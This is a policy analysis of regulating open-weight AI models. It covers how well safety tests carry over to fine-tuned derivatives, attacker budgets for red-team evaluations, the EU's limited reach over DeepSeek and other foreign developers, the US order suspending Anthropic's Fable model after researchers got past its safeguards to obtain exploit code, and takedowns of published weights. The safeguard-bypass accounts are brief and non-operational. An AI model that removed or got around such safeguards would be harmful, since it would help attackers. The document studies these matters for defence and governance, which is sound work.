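Toh and Jain argue that a safety evaluation of a base model does not carry over to its derivatives. This is right for tests of refusal, since a derivative may no longer refuse anything, but too strong for tests of ability. Light fine-tuning usually brings out abilities a model already has, as OpenAI's hacking results suggest, so a developer that tests a model's abilities with its refusals removed also learns something about most lightly fine-tuned derivatives. Any mandatory testing law that covers open weights should therefore require this test.

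A failed worst-case test is stronger evidence than a pass, because one successful attack proves that the danger exists. A pass shows only that a particular team did not succeed with its methods, data and budget. That is good evidence about attackers with fewer resources who try similar methods in the same field, but weaker evidence about a foreign intelligence service and very little evidence about a danger that nobody tested.

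A pass also ages, because people keep finding ways to get more from the same weights. Ansari notes that a capability which requires 10^26 operations of training when a model answers in one pass might require only 10^24 if the model can make many attempts or reason at length. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

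If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, 100 independent attempts give an 87% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are rarely independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional hacking problems. They thought that many attempts might be practical for an attacker privately searching public code for flaws, but would deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live network. Extra computing does not help with every task, since having several copies of gpt-oss vote on the answer did not improve its biology results.

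When such techniques appear, retesting an open-weight model can only help warn potential victims and inform decisions about the next release. The studies so far give no reliable way to calculate the safety margin the first test would need.

### Tests that would settle the question

The existing studies are hard to compare because they assume very different attackers. GRAM was tested against attacks using half a million tokens and the filtered models against attacks using 300 million, while OpenAI assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget. Even one type of attack can vary in its data, training settings and length, and a safeguard that withstands one version may fail against another.

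Independent testers could resolve much of this by attacking each protected model at several stated budgets, such as $100, $10,000 and $1 million. Each budget would have to cover data and expert labour as well as chips. Testers would choose their own methods, and an attack would count as successful only if the model kept its general abilities. They would measure how much the model helps with realistic dangerous tasks, including when it can search for information, and compare that with the help an unprotected model of similar ability gives. The protected models would also need to be much larger than those in most of these studies.

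If data filtering or removable modules in a model close to the frontier could withstand an attacker spending $1 million to defeat them, requiring developers to use them would protect the public long after release, at least from criminals without large resources. If $100 were enough to defeat them, as it probably is for ordinary refusals, regulators would have to base the release decision on what the model can do without safeguards. An intermediate result would be useful because it would show which attackers a safeguard stops. But even a strong safeguard would achieve little if the attacker could download an equally capable model from a developer that had not used it.

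## Whether the law can reach developers and modifiers abroad

Chinese laboratories publish many of the most capable open-weight models, so a law requiring tests or safeguards will have limited effect unless it also influences developers in China. Writing such a law is easy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies anywhere that offer services to people in the EU, and the AI Act applies to developers anywhere that place a model on the EU market. Enforcement is harder, because the regulator must also detect breaches and impose a penalty that matters to the offender. The difficulty depends on who the offender is:

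| | Jurisdiction | Detection | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign company that sells in the regulator's market | Usually clear | Fairly easy, since the regulator can try the product and question the company | Strong if the company has local assets or values its local sales |
| Foreign company that only publishes weights | Possible under laws such as the AI Act, but the company may dispute it | Easy for the model's abilities, hard for how the company trained and tested it | Weak, unless the company hopes to sell there or its own government helps |
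| Anonymous individual | Clear if the person lives in the country, often doubtful otherwise | Hard for uploads, nearly impossible for private use | Severe if the police can find and arrest the person, otherwise none |

In 2025 DeepSeek ran a chatbot that Europeans used and also published its models' weights. European regulators had some influence over the chatbot but almost none over the weights.

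### DeepSeek and the European authorities

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and within days its app was the most popular in Apple's American store. DeepSeek disclosed in its privacy policy that it stored users' data in China. On 28 January the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, asked the company what personal data it collected, why, and whether it kept the data on Chinese servers. DeepSeek answered the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it.

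The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's app had gone from the Apple and Google stores, but the website still worked and existing users could still log in. The Garante concluded that DeepSeek was offering a service to people in Italy and that the GDPR therefore applied. It ordered the company to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and warned of fines and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. The breaches it listed included an inadequate privacy policy, available only in English, and the lack of a representative in the EU.

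Other authorities soon followed, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026). Regulators in Ireland, France, Greece, the Netherlands, Croatia, Poland and Germany examined the service or questioned the company. Consumer groups filed complaints in Belgium, Spain and Portugal, and the authorities in Luxembourg and Lithuania warned the public. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, expanded its task force on ChatGPT to cover other AI companies.

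DeepSeek complied slowly. In mid-February it published a privacy policy with a section for European users. It appointed an EU representative, the Vienna firm Prighter, only on 28 May, a week after the Greek authority ordered it to. Christakis and Raj conclude that a specific order like this, where anyone can see whether the company has obeyed, may work faster than a broad investigation. But appointing a representative is one of the easiest things a regulator can ask for, so DeepSeek's compliance is weak evidence of how it would respond to a more demanding order.

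On 6 May 2025, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app from German stores, stop sending personal data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it there. DeepSeek did not comply, so the Commissioner (2025) reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. The notices were not binding, and both companies kept the app in their German stores. Berlin's legal argument may also have been weak. Christakis and Raj note that, under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, the GDPR's rules on transfers abroad do not cover a foreign company that collects data directly from users.

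In South Korea, by contrast, the company admitted to the privacy regulator that it had not taken Korean law into account, and on 15 February it suspended new downloads of its app. It then appointed a local representative, let users exclude their prompts from training, and stopped sending prompts to another Chinese company. The app returned to Korean stores on 28 April, while the Italian order was still in force in January 2026.

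Christakis and Raj suggest that DeepSeek took the Korean regulator more seriously because the regulator had previously ordered the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. Korea may also have mattered more to DeepSeek commercially than any single European country. Both explanations are plausible, as is a simpler one that Christakis and Raj also mention, which is that DeepSeek reportedly had fewer than 200 employees and may have struggled to answer a dozen authorities at once.

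None of these measures removed the weights from circulation. CEPS treats this as evidence that European law cannot reach a downloadable file, but the Italian order concerned only the personal data that DeepSeek processed through its own service. It did not affect people who run R1 on their own computers, because they send DeepSeek no data. The case shows that a data protection order is the wrong tool for controlling weights, but not how DeepSeek or Hugging Face would have responded to an order under a safety law to stop distributing them.

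According to US government testers cited by Christakis and Raj, worldwide downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face grew by 960% in the nine months after R1's release. European regulators had no power over most of those downloads. Use of DeepSeek stayed low in Europe and North America, where regulators and employers had discouraged it, but people there also had plenty of alternatives. Microsoft's researchers estimated DeepSeek's share of the market at 89% in China, 43% in Russia and 11 to 18% in several African countries, so the company could lose access to Italy and still have many users elsewhere.

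### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

The American company Clearview AI shows what can happen when a foreign company refuses to pay a fine. It collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool for searching them. France fined it €20 million in 2022 for breaching the GDPR and ordered it to comply within two months. IAPP's *CNIL orders additional 5.2M euro fine against Clearview AI* reports that the French authority added a €5.2 million penalty after the company sent no proof that it had complied.

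Italy also fined Clearview AI €20 million in 2022. Three years later, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*, the company had neither paid nor deleted the data, and the Italian authority was still seeking help from the US Federal Trade Commission to officially notify the company. The Greek newsroom Solomon (2025) and its Italian partner IrpiMedia found that Clearview had paid none of the roughly €100 million in penalties imposed by European authorities.

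In Britain the dispute is still about jurisdiction. Clearview went to the Court of Appeal in October 2026 to challenge a £7.5 million fine. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes the case as a test of how far British law extends to companies abroad. The campaign group Privacy International argues that working for foreign police forces does not exempt the company from British data protection law. Clearview replies that its technology does not monitor people's behaviour (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). It also says an order to delete British data could end its business. A regulator can therefore spend years establishing that its law applies before it tries to collect a fine.

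Courts rarely enforce another country's fines, and friendly relations between Europe and the United States have not solved this problem. Fines against a Chinese laboratory would probably be at least as hard to collect. Criminal law may put more pressure on developers, because managers who travel to Europe could face arrest even if their company owns nothing there. The privacy group noyb has tried this by filing a criminal complaint against Clearview (reported in Briefly's *Clearview AI faces criminal heat for ignoring EU data fines*).

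Many AI developers have more to lose in Europe than Clearview does. For example, Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026) reports that Siemens has expanded its work with Alibaba's cloud business and built Qwen models into its industrial software. Alibaba could lose European contracts if it defied the EU. A laboratory that publishes weights without selling anything in Europe has much less reason to worry.

### The EU's powers since August 2026

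Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models through its AI Office. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Office can demand documents from a developer, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the source code. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or, in the worst case, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

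The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two figures are equal at a turnover of €500 million:

€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million

Under the EU AI Act, a laboratory with annual turnover below €500 million risks a fine of at most €15 million, while Christoph calculates that Alphabet, Google's parent company, could owe more than €9 billion. The Act's fines mainly threaten large companies that already have European offices.

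The Office can download a model with open weights and test it without asking the developer, so a foreign laboratory cannot hide what the model can do. The Office would still need cooperation to find out how the laboratory trained the model and which tests it ran before release. Withdrawal is the Office's weakest power, because it would not affect copies already downloaded.

The EU AI Act requires a developer outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative before offering a general-purpose model in the EU, unless the model qualifies for the open-source exemption, which excludes systemic-risk models. The representative keeps the model's documentation and deals with the AI Office. If it has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the Office why. The regulator therefore gets a contact in the EU and possibly an early warning, but no access to the developer's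 money. A developer willing to ignore the Act can also fail to appoint a representative.

The Office is small for the job. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Office has 145 employees, including 34 in the team for regulation and compliance and 38 in the team for AI safety. The Commission has proposed adding 38 more, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research organisation, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. If it did, it could manage to oversee a handful of Chinese laboratories, but not thousands of modifiers.

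The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler founded Prighter, the firm that represents DeepSeek under the GDPR. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Chinese developers may have been among the recipients, but the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

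The Commission has directed most of its public pressure at American companies. In September, after OpenAI's agents had caused several incidents, a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about such incidents (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The closest public sign of action on a Chinese developer comes from MLex's *China’s DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks*, which cites an internal document saying the AI Office was monitoring DeepSeek closely over surveillance, military uses and misuse. The Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation, order or fine against any Chinese open-weight developer.

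Timing may be part of the reason. The original R1 is old enough to fall under the grace period, which generally runs until August 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July 2026, too late for the grace period to apply.

Chinese developers have also largely stayed out of the EU's voluntary codes. The code of practice for general-purpose models gives signatories a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, but names no Chinese developer. A separate code on labelling AI-generated content has about 190 signatories, but Huxiu reports that none of China's model developers are among them and that the only Chinese company named is the computer maker Lenovo.

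Refusing to sign the general-purpose code is not a breach, and Meta has not signed it either. The Commission has said it will trust signatories more and send other developers more requests for information. Huxiu suggests Chinese laboratories also fear that promoting their weights in Europe could prompt Beijing to restrict exports. This is speculation, but if it is true, European regulators have less influence over these companies than their own government does.

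### Anonymous modifiers

Even a well-staffed AI Office would rarely deal with the person who strips a model's safeguards and uploads the result under a false name. The site hosting the model may have the uploader's email address and connection records, which police can obtain with a court order if the host is within the court's reach. Someone who uses a throwaway account and hides their connection leaves much less evidence. If the modifier never publishes anything, the police may have no reason to look for them until after an attack.

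The law might also reach individuals who give away a dangerous model, not only businesses. The AI Act does exempt people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from its duties on deployers. But Soares describes a German case, under a different law, in which three people faced criminal charges for publishing videos from a sanctioned Russian broadcaster on a free website. The court rejected the argument that they could not count as operators because nobody had paid them.

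Once the police have identified a modifier in their own country, they have more power over that person than most regulators have over a foreign company, because the threat of prison is hard to ignore. A modifier abroad is much safer from prosecution, because the police would need the other country's help, and some countries, including China, do not extradite their own citizens. Criminal law could therefore deter people who publish dangerous derivatives openly, especially at home, but it would not reach most private modification or much of what happens overseas.

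### What China can require of its own developers

Chinese laboratories have most of their staff, offices and bank accounts in China, so the Chinese government has power over them that European regulators lack. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, says Beijing could certainly stop them from publishing weights, by law or by other means. He infers that officials did not see the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. His inference seems right, though officials may not have tested the models thoroughly before reaching this view.

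China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must prevent illegal content, and those whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules were designed mainly for chatbots with Chinese users and give officials little formal control over model weights that a laboratory publishes for foreigners to run. However, a company that depends on official goodwill may do what officials want without a formal order.

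The export controls that China proposed in October 2026 would partly fill this gap. According to AsiaOne, they would exempt technology already released as open source and simplify licensing for open-source exports. If the final rules keep this arrangement, Beijing could let most releases through quickly and still have a formal opportunity to stop one.

Observers disagree about whether it would use that opportunity. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called on countries to encourage open source, which some took as a commitment to open weights. Webster points out that Xi also asked in that speech for AI to be secure and controllable, and argues that the government has not decided how to balance openness with security and control. Open releases bring Chinese technology into foreign companies and put pressure on American competitors' prices.

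Mark Witzke, a researcher on technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that China may decide open models are too dangerous to release as they approach the cyber and biological risks of Anthropic's Mythos. Webster also thinks cyber threats to Chinese interests could lead the government to limit open releases. He doubts that fear of dissidents would, because Chinese platforms already verify users' identities and monitor what they say.

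Foreign governments can't rely on China to protect them. China has a strong reason to block a model that could help someone start a pandemic, since the disease would spread to China too. It has less reason to block one that mainly threatens foreign computer systems, although attackers could use the same weights against Chinese targets. It might also restrict a harmless model to keep a commercial or military advantage. Chinese controls could therefore reduce the supply of dangerous weights without matching the restrictions Europe or the United States would choose.

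### International agreement

If each government has most power over its own developers, the obvious solution is for governments to agree on what to require of them. The United States and China matter most, because their companies build nearly all the leading models. They planned talks on AI safety for September 2026. To be useful for open-weight models, an agreement would need a common list of dangerous capabilities, tests that both governments trusted, and a promise by each to stop its own laboratories from publishing any model that failed. Breaches would be easier to detect than those of most arms control agreements, because anyone can download and test a published model. But neither government could easily check what the other's laboratories kept private.

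A wider proposal would create an international body to monitor AI safety. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Finland and Norway lead the initiative, which 20 other countries have signed and the EU supports. The American government opposes international regulation, arguing that it would hold back innovation, and President Trump has called the idea that AI threatens human existence a "hoax". Canada has proposed a similar institution called the Technology Stability Board. In an open letter in November, several European organisations and researchers asked EU leaders to support the Canadian proposal.

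Neither body yet has power over any developer. A monitoring body could still help with detection by testing new models and warning its members, which would suit countries that cannot afford their own AI office. It could not punish a laboratory unless the laboratory's government agreed to act on its findings. A body without the United States or China would lack the cooperation of the governments that matter most.

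European leaders hope that American politics will change. According to Uuk, voters' worries about AI helped the Democrats win both chambers of Congress in November, and the EU then renewed its push for a global pact. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees Congress as a possible partner on global rules but expects progress to be slow. Existing cooperation is more modest. The EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea belong to a network that is developing shared methods for testing advanced models, so a regulator in one country may be able to use another's results.

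### A contested case

The best evidence would come from a dispute between the AI Office and a developer that has published a systemic-risk model but has no assets in Europe. The Office would ask for the developer's safety tests, run its own evaluation and, if it found an unacceptable risk, order the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. Full compliance would show that access to the European market, or the developer's reputation, gives the EU power over a company it cannot easily fine.

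If the developer refused to comply with the order, it would still matter whether European companies stopped using the model. Losing customers such as Siemens might lead the developer to change its next release even if a fine could not. If the developer lost little business and published its next model in the same way, the EU would have to rely on the companies that distribute models or on the developer's own government. A case against Alibaba would be a weaker test of the law's reach, because Alibaba already has business in Europe to protect.

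A case of this kind would reveal little about whether criminal law can reach individuals. To find out, police in several countries could take a random sample of, say, 200 accounts that had uploaded models without safeguards and try to identify the owners, using only the powers they would have in a real investigation. If they could name most of the owners and found many of them in cooperating countries, an offence of publishing such models could deter a good deal of open distribution. If they could name only a few, legislators would know not to rely on such an offence.

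## Whether access restrictions hold once imposed

When a government cannot make a developer or modifier obey the law, it can still try to stop people from getting the model. How well this works depends mostly on who holds the weights. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent a letter that ended access to two hosted models worldwide within hours. But when hosts have removed published models, other people have reuploaded copies.

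### The order against Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Mayer Brown, the letter required a licence before any foreign person could access either model, even if that person worked for Anthropic in the United States.

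Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. It also asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for "all users in all regions", as LBC (2026) reported. Anthropic's other models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

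The concern turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code. The tested models included Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model that a letter to Anthropic could not affect. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw. However, US government testers agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong, both before and after Anthropic improved them.

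The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos, including their foreign employees, but the letter allowing this did not mention Fable, Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. The department lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

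### Is using a hosted model an export?

The order treated foreigners' use of Fable as an export, although no weights leave Anthropic's servers. American rules treat some disclosures inside the country as exports, so a company that shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in California may need the same licence as it would to send the material to that person's home country. But a Fable customer sees only answers, and the Commerce Department had not treated such remote use as an export in its earlier opinions.

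Mayer Brown raises two further problems. Export law defines technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, but the letter named no item for which the models were required. The department also relied on a power to keep goods from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but it applied the licence requirement to foreigners of every nationality.

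*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the government's side. Export controls have always covered software and intangible technology. If officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop access at once and settle the technical merits later. This is a good argument for acting quickly, but it rests on the undefended assumption that access is an export. The government might have a stronger case if it claimed control only over particular answers, such as working exploit code, though that would not justify requiring a licence for ordinary requests, such as a Canadian asking for help with a spreadsheet.

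No court has ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have it set aside, according to The Next Web (2026). The company dropped the case after access returned, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane, in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The department could therefore send a similar letter again, and the recipient would face the same uncertainty. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has often used such private letters to restrict chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but never on this scale.

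### Speed, precision and cost

The order worked almost perfectly as a way to cut off a hosted model. Within four days of launch, Fable was already receiving 22 requests for every 100 to the established Claude Opus 4.8 on Vercel's gateway, which passes requests from business software to many AI models. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) records that Fable was then offline for the rest of the month.

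The order was much less precise. It was aimed at foreigners but cut off Americans too, including companies that used Mythos to find flaws in their own software. It also shut out many of the engineers who build such models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, say that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born. The order would have affected a smaller share, since some of these people have become citizens.

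A list of approved users is more precise, and the government began using one on 26 June. OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 first to partners the government had approved. This approach requires the company to know its customers before an order arrives. It also leaves out the small businesses and individuals who make up most of a popular model's users.

Anthropic disabled the models for everyone, so nobody learned whether a ban on foreigners alone would have held. Some foreigners would probably have kept access, because resellers had already used false identities to supply Chinese laboratories with Claude, and a nationality check would have had to detect those identities.

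Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the order, but then recovered, according to *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, Financial Times, 2026). Annualised revenue was $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July. The security benefit is harder to identify. The new filter closed one gap, but the department might have got the same result by asking Anthropic to fix the gap while the model stayed online.

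If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, a letter three days later could have stopped the company's own service and perhaps further downloads from American hosts, but it could not have stopped people from using existing copies.

### Removing published models

Meta tried to limit access to its first LLaMA model in February 2023 by giving the weights only to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta asked hosts to take copies down, but the weights kept circulating.

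Removals of image models have had similar results. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 3,000 suspected entries of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a collection of image links used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5. He recommended that hosts stop distributing models based on version 1.5 unless they had safeguards. Runway, which had published version 1.5, deleted its copy from Hugging Face in August 2024 without explaining why. Other users uploaded a copy to the same site.

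The best counts are of models that imitate real people, which users often use to make sexual images without consent. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt's 2025 study *Deepfakes on Demand* found almost 35,000 of these models available to download, mostly on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times, and 96% of the models depicted women. Under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025. By July, according to the news site 404 Media, users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

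That is about one seventh of the number in the study:

5,000 ÷ 35,000 ≈ 14%

The two counts used different methods. Neither includes copies on private drives or smaller sites, so the true share that survived is certainly higher. Still, the ban probably made many of the models harder for a casual user to find. It did less to stop anyone willing to make a new model, which the study found could be done with 20 photographs, a good home computer and about 15 minutes.

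Hosts have removed language models less systematically. Hugging Face had flagged only a small share of the altered models that *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found there, so their continued availability is weak evidence of how well a determined removal campaign would work.

### Hardware as a barrier

Someone who has the weights still needs a machine with enough memory to run them. Developers often store each parameter in half a byte to save space. For a model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, the weights then take up:

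2.8 × 10^12 × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

An accelerator such as NVIDIA's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 17.5 of them:

1,400 GB ÷ 80 GB = 17.5, rounded up to 18

This is a minimum, because the model also needs memory for the text it is processing. A model with 8 billion parameters needs only 4 gigabytes for its weights.

The rental prices below assume $3 an hour for each accelerator:

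| Model | Memory for the weights | 80 GB accelerators | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, half a byte each | 4 GB | None; a good laptop is enough | None |
| 120 billion parameters, half a byte each | 60 GB | 1 | $3 |
| 2.8 trillion parameters, a quarter of a byte each | 700 GB | 9 | $27 |
| 2.8 trillion parameters, half a byte each | 1,400 GB | 18 | $54 |

The hardware requirement stops almost nobody from using the smallest model, though it stops most individuals from running the largest one at home and would discourage a small firm from buying the machines. But renting 18 accelerators for an eight-hour day would cost $432, and renting the 64 that Moonshot recommends for K3 would cost about $1,500. A criminal group that expects a large ransom can afford that. Its main difficulty would be finding a cloud company that did not check its identity or notice what it was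 doing.

Compressing each parameter to a quarter of a byte lowers the barrier further by halving the memory needed, though it usually reduces quality somewhat. A user can also keep most of the weights in a computer's ordinary memory or on its drive and load them as needed. The model then runs too slowly for a commercial service, but it is still usable for a job that can be left running for a week.

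Smaller successors weaken the barrier most. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, stored at half a byte per parameter, fits on one accelerator. If a future model of that size matched K3, anyone could run it for $3 an hour, and a rule that relied on K3's size would no longer limit access to the same ability.

### Where the users went

After the June order, Marc Warner, chief executive of the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall, in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (2026), that almost nobody had taken seriously the idea that the United States could cut off access. Arno Schäfer, who runs the Finnish cloud company UpCloud, said customers now saw digital sovereignty as a question of business continuity. UpCloud stands to gain if they act on that view. Three days after the order, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called for more European autonomy and described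 the order as a further step towards making such cut-offs normal.

These statements express worry and intention, which other considerations may outweigh. Birchall cites research by the cloud platform CUDO Compute in which 46% of British organisations said geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI work in home markets. But 43% said cost and performance mattered more than sovereignty when they chose where to run it.

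*KI aus China?* (2026), a survey by the German industry association Bitkom, found no sign of a move away from American suppliers. Bitkom surveyed 603 companies with at least 20 employees by phone between early July and mid-August. Among those that used AI, 76% used ChatGPT, up from 70% a year earlier, and the shares using Microsoft's and Google's assistants also rose. Only 2% used DeepSeek and 1% used Alibaba's Qwen, and no company named the French developer Mistral.

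The survey is a limited test of the June order because only 3% of these companies used Claude, so few had lost anything. It also recorded which tools each company used but not how much it used them, and it would have missed companies that had only begun to plan a move. Even so, it would have shown a rush to Chinese or European models, and it did not.

Usage data from the United States show more movement. Ramp, a company that handles business payments, tracks what its American customers buy. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) and its sequel, *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, give the figures for payments below. The figures for tokens and spending come from Vercel's gateway:

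| Measure | Before June | June 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight share of tokens on the gateway | 11% (April) | 29% | 36% |
| Open-weight share of spending on the gateway | Under 4% (April) | Under 4% | Nearly 9% |
| American businesses paying Anthropic | 41.0% (May) | 42.4% | 43.5% |
| AI-buying businesses that use platforms offering many models, including open ones | 4.5% (January) | 5.8% | 6.1% |

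Open models' share of gateway traffic had been rising since April, but the timing of the growth does not fit users switching because of the order. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) gives single-day shares of 28.4% on 24 June, in the middle of the shutdown, and 62% on 22 August. The June figure is close to that month's average, and the steep rise came after Fable was available again. Fear of another order may have contributed to the later growth, but so may price and newly released models such as K3.

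During the shutdown, daily use of one Chinese model, GLM-5.2, rose about 50-fold on Vercel's gateway between 16 June and the end of the month. However, the model was new, so its use started from almost nothing, and it cost about a fifth as much as Opus 4.8. At least some of its users had moved from older GLM models.

Price is also the reason companies give. Kitson (2026) reports in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic to DeepSeek to cut costs, and that Coinbase and Shopify adopted Chinese models partly for the same reason. Analysts and investors told Hammond in August that price and performance mattered more than political uncertainty when customers chose a model.

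Most companies added open models without giving up American ones. Of the businesses in Ramp's June data that used platforms offering many models, 93.2% also paid Anthropic. A company that kept its subscription but sent half its work elsewhere would still count as a customer, so this measure could hide a partial switch. Card payments tracked by another finance company suggest some spending moved for a time. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's share rose from 47.6% in June to 67.9% in July, while OpenAI's fell from 49.9% to 30.0%. If the shutdown caused part of that swing, the customers went mainly to another American company and soon came back. But a few large bills can change these figures considerably.

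The order lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's customers could use its older models throughout. A longer ban, or one covering every leading American model, would give customers much more reason to leave.

### Who is stopped

The effect of a restriction depends on how much trouble a person will take to get around it:

| Actor | Restriction on a hosted model | Removal of published weights from hosts | Hardware needed for the largest models |
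|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant firm | Stops use at once | Stops most new use | Raises the cost; the firm can rent |
| Casual misuser | Stops use of that model; others remain | Makes the model harder to find | Prevents private use, but not use of small models |
| Organised criminal | Causes delay; false accounts are an option | Does little | Adds a modest cost and some risk of detection |
| State | May block open use, but not theft or false accounts | Does almost nothing | Does little for a state with its own data centres |

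The June order is direct evidence only about firms that obey the law. The other judgements are inferences from the fraud against Anthropic, the fate of the image models and the price of computing. This evidence suggests that restrictions on published weights mainly affect people with little determination. Such restrictions can still be worthwhile against harms such as sexual deepfakes, which many people make casually, but they are worth much less against an attack that needs only one capable group.

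Hosts could supply much of the missing evidence. Before removing a model, a host could record its weekly downloads. After the removal, researchers could search other hosts and file-sharing networks for 90 days, comparing weights to identify renamed or slightly altered copies. A 90% fall in total downloads across all copies would show that removal had substantially reduced access, while a return to the old level within a month would show that users had only moved to other sources.

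For hosted models, Anthropic and its resellers could compare customers who used Fable before 12 June with similar customers who did not. Daily records would show whether the Fable users moved to an older Claude model, another American service or open weights, and whether they came back in July. Separate figures for Europe would show whether the executives who talked about leaving did so.

Neither study would show how misuse changed. Measuring that would require police and incident responders to record which model an attacker used, where it ran and how the attacker got it. Access restrictions could obstruct many attackers if most used hosted services or had recently downloaded a model from a major site, but if most ran old copies on their own machines, governments would do better to spend the effort on defence.

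## How much time restriction buys, and who gains from it

A restriction that determined people eventually get around can still help if it delays them while others prepare. The best closed models usually gain a dangerous ability some months before any open-weight model does. During those months, the developer can monitor everyone who uses the ability, and defenders can use it to look for their own weaknesses. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls this interval "preparation time". The value of extending it depends on how long it already is, how much time defenders need, and which defenders can use that time.

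### How far behind open models are

The newest estimate puts the best open-weight model about three months behind closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index that combines many benchmarks to find when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

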